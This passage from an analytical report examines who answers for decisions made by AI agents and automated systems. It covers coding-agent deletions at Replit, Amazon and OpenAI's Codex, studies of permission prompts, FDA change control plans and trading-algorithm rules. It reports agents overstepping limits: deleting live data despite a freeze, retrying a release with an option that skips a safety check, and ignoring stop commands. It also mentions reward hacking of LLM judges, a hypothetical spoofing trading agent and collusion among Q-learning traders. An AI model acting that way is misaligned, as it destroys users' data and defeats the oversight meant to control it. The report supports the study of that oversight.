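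When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and an explanation that it had panicked. This was a language model's reply to an accusation, so it is weak evidence of why the command ran. Software also cannot bear the consequences of a decision. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame on the company's behalf and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Lemkin blamed the tool, though he told Fortune he should have challenged its claim about the lost data.

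Within 72 hours, Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on a development database and, for most apps, reads live data through a copy it cannot alter. This protects live data much better than the freeze did, because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

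### Amazon's 13-hour outage

The Amazon case is harder to reconstruct because the company and the press disagree about the cause. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that a system used by Amazon's cloud customers went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

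Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at the cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

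Amazon's and the Financial Times' accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible, since Amazon's explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment and the Financial Times' describes how the deletion came about. The Verge, in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explained that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it pushes a change. This time it had its operator's permissions, which somebody had mistakenly made broader than expected. Engineers had authorised Kiro to make changes, but neither account mentions anyone approving the deletion.

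Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that person could have told an investigator why deletion had seemed the right fix. "User error" also leaves open whether the fault lay with whoever set the permissions, whoever let Kiro work without supervision, or whoever should have checked either decision. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems customers use), so a second person checks the decision that, by Amazon's diagnosis, went wrong.

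A further dispute in March 2026 concerned outages at Amazon's retail site. Internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but Fortune (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the reference disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon may well have corrected an error, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a good reason to keep earlier versions of an incident report and the reason for each change.

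### The deleted home folders

Several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported similar losses in July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a whole production database, and another developer, Joey Kudish, reported losing files that he had backed up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault.

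OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and found a common pattern, according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on its coding agent Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of these users had switched on "full access" and were running Codex without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach. The model tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted $HOME by mistake, along with the user's files. This explanation fits Shumer's loss well but does not obviously account for Lemos's database.

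These users had approved every action in advance by choosing full access, but OpenAI did not blame them for the deletions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the company said the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in unprotected mode, and it promised extra safeguards and documentation that steers users to safer settings. By August, Codex was checking the target of every deletion command before running it, as Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported.

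There is no sign in any of these cases that a person read and approved the destructive command. Whether a permission prompt would have prevented the damage depends on whether people read such prompts.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't show that users have stopped paying attention. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who studies every word will still approve 99.9% of them. It is therefore too simple to say that a 99% approval rate probably means a rubber stamp, as Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suggests in a quote in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. To find out whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit, somebody has to plant a command that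 an attentive person would refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command.

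Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its *auto mode* classifier, a second language model that checks an agent's actions and can block them. It blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

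The fall from 17% to 5% looks like *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention from repeatedly answering the same kind of question. But fatigue cannot explain why more than four in five testers approved the command while they were still fresh. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, may be part of the answer. The experiment could not isolate this effect because no tester reviewed the same commands from a human colleague. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

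Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Developers protecting their own company's data would presumably do better than 13.6%, though how much better is unknown. The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

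The classifier makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. It is probably better than a tired person clicking "allow", but Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Approved steps and unapproved outcomes

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that oversight usually happens at the wrong level. Users describe a task in ordinary language and the software asks for permission one operation at a time, but the harm appears only in the outcome. A reviewer can therefore read every command and still approve a disaster, and a log might contain 47 approvals without showing what their combined result would be.

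Suppose an agent is trying to speed up a shop's customer database. Over an afternoon, it asks for permission to do three things:

1. Pause the nightly backup, which is slowing down the tests. That is safe for a day, because older backups exist.
2. Delete old backup files, because the disk is full. That is safe while the live data is intact.
3. Drop the customer table and rebuild it with a better layout. That is safe if there is a backup to reload the records from.

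After the third step, the customer records are gone and no copy exists. Each approval was reasonable given what the user assumed about everything else. The danger of each step depended on what the earlier steps had changed, but each prompt shows only the current step. To catch the problem, the user would have had to remember two answers from perhaps 50 prompts earlier.

The logic is sound, but Huang's main examples support it only weakly. Huang describes the Replit deletion as the product of many unchallenged operations, but the agent had been explicitly told to change nothing, so any write to the live database was a violation. At Amazon, the usual two-person sign-off did not stop the change. In both cases approval was missing or had no force, and neither involved a person who carefully approved a series of harmless steps.

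Approving only the outcome has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the method open. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents overstepped. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. In another, a command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In both cases, the agent pursued an approved goal using a method that hadn't been approved. The classifier is prone to a related mistake. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as covering the new action.

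When someone approves an outcome, the approval has to include what the agent must leave alone. Huang describes a Google DeepMind proposal that people should delegate a task only if software can verify the result, and that each part of the agent's plan should have its own limits on authority. Huang argues that, by this standard, most open-ended requests grant a licence rather than define a task. The proposal would rule out a lot of useful work, since a developer who asks for a faster database often cannot specify the result in advance. It is easier to specify which data the agent can touch.

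The limit also has to stay in force. Huang describes a Meta researcher who told an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until instructed. Her restriction, like Lemkin's freeze, existed only as text, and when the agent's memory system dropped it, the agent began deleting messages in bulk.

### Fewer prompts, or quicker interruptions

One reply is that prompts work if people see them only when it matters. Luciana Rousseau of the recruitment company Morson Group told ITPro that supervisors of fast systems should concentrate on "exceptions, consequences and behavioural signals". An agent that handles invoices might settle small discrepancies itself but would need separate verification to change a supplier's bank details. In the same article, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware warned that employees given a long queue and little explanation will click through it and then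 take the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another design, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, a 39% rejection rate means many users are reading the plans.

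The number of prompts could also fall substantially. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. If that rate held for a session of 1,000 actions, a person would have to consider eight. A model did that classification as well, and it did not always have information about what the actions led to.

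The hard part is picking out the eight. A command to delete a temporary folder is routine, but the same command deletes the user's own files if $HOME still points to them. Software that sorts actions by their wording would miss the difference, and a person might too. Checking the command's target, as Codex now does, is more reliable than asking someone to approve its text.

The other reply is that experienced users supervise by watching and stepping in. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

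That is plausible, but the figures do not show that interrupting prevents harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users who approve everything automatically also have more occasion to interrupt, since they are not asked before each action and cannot object then.

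Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching and the agent to stop when told. The longest turns in Claude Code ran past 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long. The Meta researcher was watching and sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting email until she shut down the process by hand.

The evidence therefore favours asking permission only for consequential actions, limiting what the agent can access, and checking its other actions automatically. Prompting for every action produces the most recorded approvals but has the least support. Interrupting the agent is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, such as edits to code with a saved history, but it offers little protection against a deletion that finishes in seconds.

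Anthropic has moved away from permission prompts. On 14 August 2026 it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while still recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. In auto mode, a classifier approves most of the actions that a developer used to approve. No person decides on those commands individually, so the human decision left to examine is the choice of mode and its rules, which Anthropic made for any developer who never changed the setting.

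## Medical software: approving a learning system's future changes in advance

Claude Code's auto mode approves commands under rules that people set beforehand. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers ask it to approve the limits of future software changes in advance. A manufacturer can then make any change within the approved limits without asking again.

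FDA normally authorises a device as it exists when the decision is made. Software that learns can change afterwards, either because its manufacturer retrains it or because it adjusts itself in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that it could then diverge from the version FDA reviewed. Ethicists call this the update problem. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) quotes Babic and colleagues, who asked whether a regulator should authorise only the submitted version or also permit an algorithm that can learn and adapt.

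Freezing the software keeps it from learning, but reviewing every change is slow. According to FDA's database, the agency received a 2025 submission for a lung-scan program called Fibresolve and decided on it 130 days later. At that pace, a manufacturer that retrained its software every month would produce four more versions before FDA decided on the first.

### What a plan contains

FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, a document in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission. FDA published its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations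 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The guidance is not binding and plans are optional, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow it.

A plan has three parts. The first, the *description of modifications*, lists the planned changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining the software to accept scans from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will implement each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

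The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each change. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff listed four areas for the protocol to cover: managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. They also recommended a table that links every planned change to its tests. The manufacturer sets the protocol's acceptance criteria before seeing any results. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites.

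The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests control those risks.

### When the manufacturer has to ask again

The webinar included a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan allowed the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy didn't fall below a preset level. Retraining made the software 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer could document the change and release it. When the manufacturer then wanted to use the software with a different dose of the drug, it needed a new submission, because the plan didn't cover dosing and the change could significantly affect safety.

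A planned change will probably also need a new submission if it misses its acceptance criteria or the manufacturer departs from the agreed methods. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too. No plan can cover a change in the device's intended use. Deviating from a plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

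FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, in which software changes itself without a person reviewing each new version. However, it treats them as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change, and recommends discussing them with the agency first. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

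The law also guards against gradual drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Under the U.S. Code, they must compare it with the existing device as FDA authorised it, before any changes made under a plan. They can use an updated version for the comparison only after that version has gone through its own submission.

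### Fibresolve's first update

Public documents cover most of this process for one device, Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria. Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It outputs either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists consider this result alongside other evidence before deciding on invasive tests such as a biopsy.

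FDA authorised the original version of Imvaria's software in 2024. On 7 November 2025, FDA (2025) cleared a change control plan for it, in a letter signed by Jessica Lamb, an assistant director. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs other than images. For each type of change, the main risk listed in the public summary is a fall in clinical performance or in how well the software works on new patients. Imvaria must show that the new version is equivalent to the previous one, using the statistical standards from the original authorisation.

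The company described its first update in July 2026. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) reported in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* that version 2 adds a second neural network, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. The software combines its output with that of the original network. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. The researchers call this a single modification, though it combines two of the three permitted kinds of change.

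They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. FDA's label restricts Fibresolve to scans with slices at most 3 mm thick, and 137 of the patients had such scans.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
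|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| 137 with thin slices | Sensitivity | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| 137 with thin slices | Specificity | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

None of these improvements is statistically significant, but the plan required only *non-inferiority*, meaning evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. Imvaria's margin was 10 percentage points, so an update passes on sensitivity or specificity if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change is above −10. The estimated change was +3.6 points for sensitivity (interval −1.2 to +9.1) and +1.4 for specificity (−0.5 to +3.7), so version 2 passed easily on both.

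Suppose Imvaria tested two hypothetical later updates. The first changes sensitivity by −3 points, with an interval from −8 to +2. It passes because the interval excludes a loss of more than 10 points, even though the update is probably slightly worse than the version it replaces. The second changes sensitivity by −6 points, with an interval from −13 to +1. It fails because its interval includes losses of more than 10 points. Imvaria could keep the old version or improve the update and test it again, but releasing the failed update would probably require a new submission.

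### What the limits can miss

A 10-point margin is generous for software that finds fewer than half the patients with the disease. According to FDA's summary, Imvaria is to compare each new version with the previous one, so small losses could also add up. Three updates that each lost 4 points might all pass, leaving the software 12 points worse than the original. Imvaria partly guards against this by also testing each version against fixed thresholds of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

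The standards behind the plan were weak from the start. In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency's review of the original version, FDA staff disagreed with the study's main targets. Imvaria had compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of five experts following strict criteria, who identified only 13% of patients with the disease but rarely raised a false alarm. It compared specificity with a fixed 80% rather than the experts' 96%, so both comparisons favoured the device. FDA still saw a "small probable benefit", given how hard the disease is to diagnose. The plan it cleared in 2025 tests updates by the standards of the original authorisation, so at least part of this weakness seems to have carried over. Comparing each update directly with an earlier version helps, because that test does not depend on the experts.

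The test data are also a problem. The patients' scans date from 2005 to 2018, and FDA warned that the results might not hold for modern equipment. It required a further study on modern scans after the device went on sale. Imvaria nevertheless tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1. It did not train the software on them, but reusing a test set is still risky, because a company that tries ten candidate updates and keeps the one with the best score may be choosing the one that happens to suit those 300 people. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation.

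Even a good test set can only reveal harm in the things that somebody decided to measure. Consider an invented set of 100 patients with a disease, 20 of them at an early stage:

| Patients with the disease | Old version finds | New version finds |
|---|---|---|
| Later stage (80) | 34 | 41 |
| Early stage (20) | 6 | 1 |
| All (100) | 40 | 42 |

Overall sensitivity rises by 2 points, so the update passes, but it now misses nearly all patients at the stage when treatment might help most. A separate check on early-stage patients would expose the problem if the manufacturer had included one. Imvaria's protocol does require subgroup checks, in which both versions found only 11.8% of patients whose lung capacity was still good. But subgroups are often too small for a firm answer, since a 10-point loss among 20 patients is only two people.

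The refund agent in the invented retail case would have raised the same difficulty. A change control plan could have set limits on the agent's average closing time and total refunds, and still missed the false reports of transit damage if nobody had thought to count them.

Approved limits on a system's results also don't determine how it reaches them. FDA's reviewers noted that Fibresolve does not interpret scans by the features that radiologists normally look for, and the summary of the plan does not explain how an updated version would weigh lung capacity against the image. Whatever strategy version 2 learned for weighing them is unapproved, even though its results fall within approved limits. That may be acceptable for software that advises specialists, who can check its output against other evidence, but it would be harder to accept in a device that acted without them.

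### Who approved what, and who can check

The plan makes some questions about responsibility much easier to answer. Someone investigating a harmful Fibresolve update could establish that FDA approved the limits on 7 November 2025 and that Imvaria was responsible for staying within them. Device manufacturers must also review, approve and record each design change. If a company followed these rules, its files should show when it approved an update, which data it used and how the update scored against each criterion. By contrast, nobody at the invented retailer approved the versions of the refund agent that came after the trial.

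Version records matter even more when several versions run at once. Version 1 assessed the 29 of 300 test patients who had no lung capacity measurement, so two people at the same hospital on the same day could get results from different models. Anyone investigating a missed diagnosis would need to know which model had assessed that patient. The new Fibresolve report lists the inputs that contributed to each result, which should help. Plans that allow separate versions for individual hospitals would make version records essential.

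Most of this evidence stays inside the company. FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements that updates must meet, but Fibresolve's contains no numerical limits. The 10-point margin became public through the company's own paper. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues state that Imvaria set it in advance, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it from FDA's summary. FDA also recommends that the authorisation letter identify the plan by title and version number, but the Fibresolve letter gives neither. The company's paper describes the plan as part of the original authorisation, whereas FDA's documents show that Imvaria added it in 2025. An investigator needs accurate dates to determine whether a company chose its limits before or after it saw the results.

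Plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The share among all AI devices is probably lower, since many predate the 2022 law. The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

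In the same study of 2024 devices, only 43.5% of public summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge, before or after an update, whether the patients a device was tested on resemble the people it will be used on.

### Manufacturers, critics and generative AI

Manufacturers value plans mainly for speed. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that improvements like theirs could previously have taken years to reach clinics, and that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay beneficial updates. These arguments are reasonable, and patients do lose something when a better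 version is delayed. But Fibresolve's update yielded three more correct diagnoses among 83 patients, a gain that may have been due to chance.

Critics mostly object that FDA leaves too much of the measurement to manufacturers. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance does not specify how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require continuing evidence that a device stays within set bounds on several measures. These include the worst losses the device might cause and its cumulative regret, which is related to the measure Hartline and colleagues proposed for auditing prices. Such monitoring could catch a decline that a single test on old scans would miss, but somebody would still have to choose the measures and the bounds.

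*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines language models used as judges to score medical software and help select its updates. A product trained to score well with such a judge may learn to raise its score without improving care, which is a form of reward hacking. The FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for these judges. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selected, but it cautions that much of its evidence is still preliminary.

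Generative AI makes it even harder to plan a medical product's changes in advance. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate products built on it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through their prompts, their safeguards or the underlying model, which often belongs to another company. FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with broad tests of knowledge and safety followed by evidence from clinical or similar conditions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do, but warned that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients.

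A change control plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when and how its device will change. Imvaria could commit to this because it controlled both versions of its model. A company that rents a language model may not be able to unless its supplier agrees to keep the old version running until the company has tested the new one.

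## Trading algorithms: named people who approve and stop them

Financial regulators in Europe require a firm that uses a trading algorithm to put one person in charge of approving it and others in charge of watching it and switching it off. Unlike the FDA with medical devices, the regulators do not review the algorithm before the firm uses it. Nobody approves individual trades, because an algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one.

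### What a trading firm has to do

The main rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must ensure, among other things, that it does not behave in unintended ways and still works in a stressed market. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its deployment and any later substantial update before it goes live. The firm also sets limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses.

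Once the algorithm is live, the trader in charge of it and a risk-control team that does not report to that trader must both watch it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Software must block orders outside set prices and sizes, and must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it disabled until a designated employee turns it back on.

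The firm also needs *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the orders it has sent to any exchange. According to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, a single decision by the firm should be enough to do this. Kill functionality cancels only orders that have not yet been filled, so a firm that reacts within a minute still owns whatever the algorithm bought in that minute.

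Every year the firm must reassess its algorithms and its approval process, and test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Risk managers write a report on the results, and senior management has to approve it.

For every material change to the software, the firm's records must show what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders must also keep the details of every order for five years, including a field that identifies the person or algorithm "responsible for the investment decision". If it was an algorithm, the firm enters a code, and an investigator has to search the change records for the person who approved that version of the algorithm.

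The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. It found better governance than in 2018 but still found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance, as Global Trading reported in *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

### Personal duties in the UK

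The UK also places duties on individuals through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm itself must certify every year that staff below this level are fit for their jobs if their work could do significant harm to the firm or its customers.

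Under the FCA's rules, these certified jobs include approving a trading algorithm, approving an amendment to one, and deciding whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations. The rules apply whether the firm built the algorithm or bought it.

The rules also cover shared sign-off, where the problem of many hands would otherwise return. If several people approve different aspects of an algorithm, all of them count as approvers. If a junior and a senior person approve the same aspect, the senior person always counts, even if they sign without reading. The junior person also counts only if the firm does not require the senior person to review the decision in detail.

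The government now intends to remove certification from statute and let regulators write replacement rules, while keeping senior managers' own duties. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents called the certificate a formality, and large firms complained of thousands of individual assessments a year. A small minority warned that the change would weaken accountability below the senior managers.

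### One change, from proposal to incident

Suppose a London bank runs a market-making algorithm, which earns money by offering to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices. A researcher retrains it by reinforcement learning on its recent live trading. Although nobody at the bank asked for it, the new version learns to exploit the fact that large sell orders tend to push a price down. It posts large sell orders, buys at the lower price, and cancels the sell orders before anyone accepts them. Traders call this spoofing, and a person who did it deliberately would be manipulating the market.

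| Stage | What happens | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A researcher submits the new version, which made 4% more profit in simulation | The researcher, for describing the change accurately |
| Testing | A separate team replays old market data and finds no breach of the limits | The head of testing, for the design and results of the tests |
| Sign-off | The head of trading approves the strategy and the head of technology approves the software | Both, as certified approvers |
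| First morning | The algorithm trades within its limits | The trader in charge and a risk officer, for monitoring it |
| Incident | A share falls 6% in seconds, an alert sounds, and the risk officer cancels all open orders | The risk officer, for acting quickly enough |
| Next day | Surveillance software flags the pattern of cancelled orders | Compliance staff, for reporting it to the FCA |
| Investigation | The FCA asks how this version came to be trading | The senior manager for trading, for having taken reasonable steps |

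This record is far better than the one the hypothetical refund agent left, and an investigator could identify every approver within an hour. But the trick had no effect in the test, because the old prices did not react to the algorithm's orders. It looked like the ordinary cancellations that market makers produce in large numbers. Both approvers saw a profitable algorithm that stayed within its limits, and neither examined the strategy.

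Frequent retraining would make sign-off harder still. The PRA's *Testing and deployment*, which sets out what the UK's bank supervisor expects, treats any variation of an algorithm as a new one that needs its own tests and approval. If the bank retrained its algorithm every night, it would need about 250 approvals a year on a strict reading, and the approvers would probably soon stop checking each one closely. If the algorithm adjusted itself during the day, there would be no obvious moment for anyone to sign. FDA's change control plans allow a range of future changes to be approved in advance, but the EU regulation has no such procedure.

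### Whose knowledge counts: Quoine v B2C2

When software makes a bad trade, a court may need to decide what the firm behind it knew. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned a program that people had written by hand.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had largely designed. He had set the software to offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each whenever there was too little market data to calculate a price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

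In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange. The program stopped placing orders, which left few offers. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money were short of collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In seven trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

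Quoine relied on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, which can release a party from a contract it made under a fundamental mistake if the other party knew of the mistake. But no human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

Four of the five judges chose the programmer's knowledge as the test. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the software's offer, and whether he had set out to exploit that. The relevant period ran from the writing of the program until the contract was formed, according to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020). Boonen had not foreseen this chain of failures. The email he sent the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", showed only what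 he realised afterwards. The majority also held that the customers were not mistaken about the price but had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, and Quoine lost the case.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what the parties actually knew once they learned of the trades, even if that was after the trades were made, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). On that test, Boonen's email is strong evidence against B2C2, and Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

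The majority formulated its test for deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority reasoned that a programmer sets the parameters and the algorithm generally does only what the programmer wrote it to do. A trained neural network can also be deterministic if nobody changes its parameters, but no programmer chose its responses. Boonen could explain why he had picked a price of 10. If the software had learned that price by trial and error, its engineers could testify only about the reward and the training data.

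The majority's test would then give firms a reason not to examine what their software had learned, because a firm that never looked would have no actual knowledge for a court to find. A court could still ask what the engineers should have known, but that is hard to establish for an opaque strategy. Mance's approach works better here because it requires only that a person recognise an absurd trade when they see it.

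The programmer may not be the right person to ask. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes the trial judge in the case, who rejected the idea of looking at whoever switched the software on. UK financial rules, which serve a different purpose, focus on a similar person, the one who approved deployment. For a learned strategy, the approver seems the better choice because they made a decision on a known date with evidence that an investigator can examine.

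### Traders that learn to hold back

Mance's test would not help if every trade looked normal. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where that could happen. Several traders repeatedly trade an asset whose value they know more about than the rest of the market does. Each decides how much to buy or sell using Q-learning, the same method as the simulated sellers that kept prices high. Large orders reveal the traders' information by moving the price towards the asset's true value.

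An invented example shows why they might hold back. A share trades at $100, and only two traders know that it is worth $110. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy, and both pay the final price. If they buy *x*₁ and *x*₂ thousand shares, the first trader's profit in thousands of dollars is *x*₁(10 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

| What they do | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
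| Both compete | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,100 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| One holds back, the other does not | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,400 and $14,100 |

Both buyers earn more if they both hold back, but each has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back. When both hold back, investors who sell to them receive less than they would if the two competed, and the price ends up further from the share's true value.

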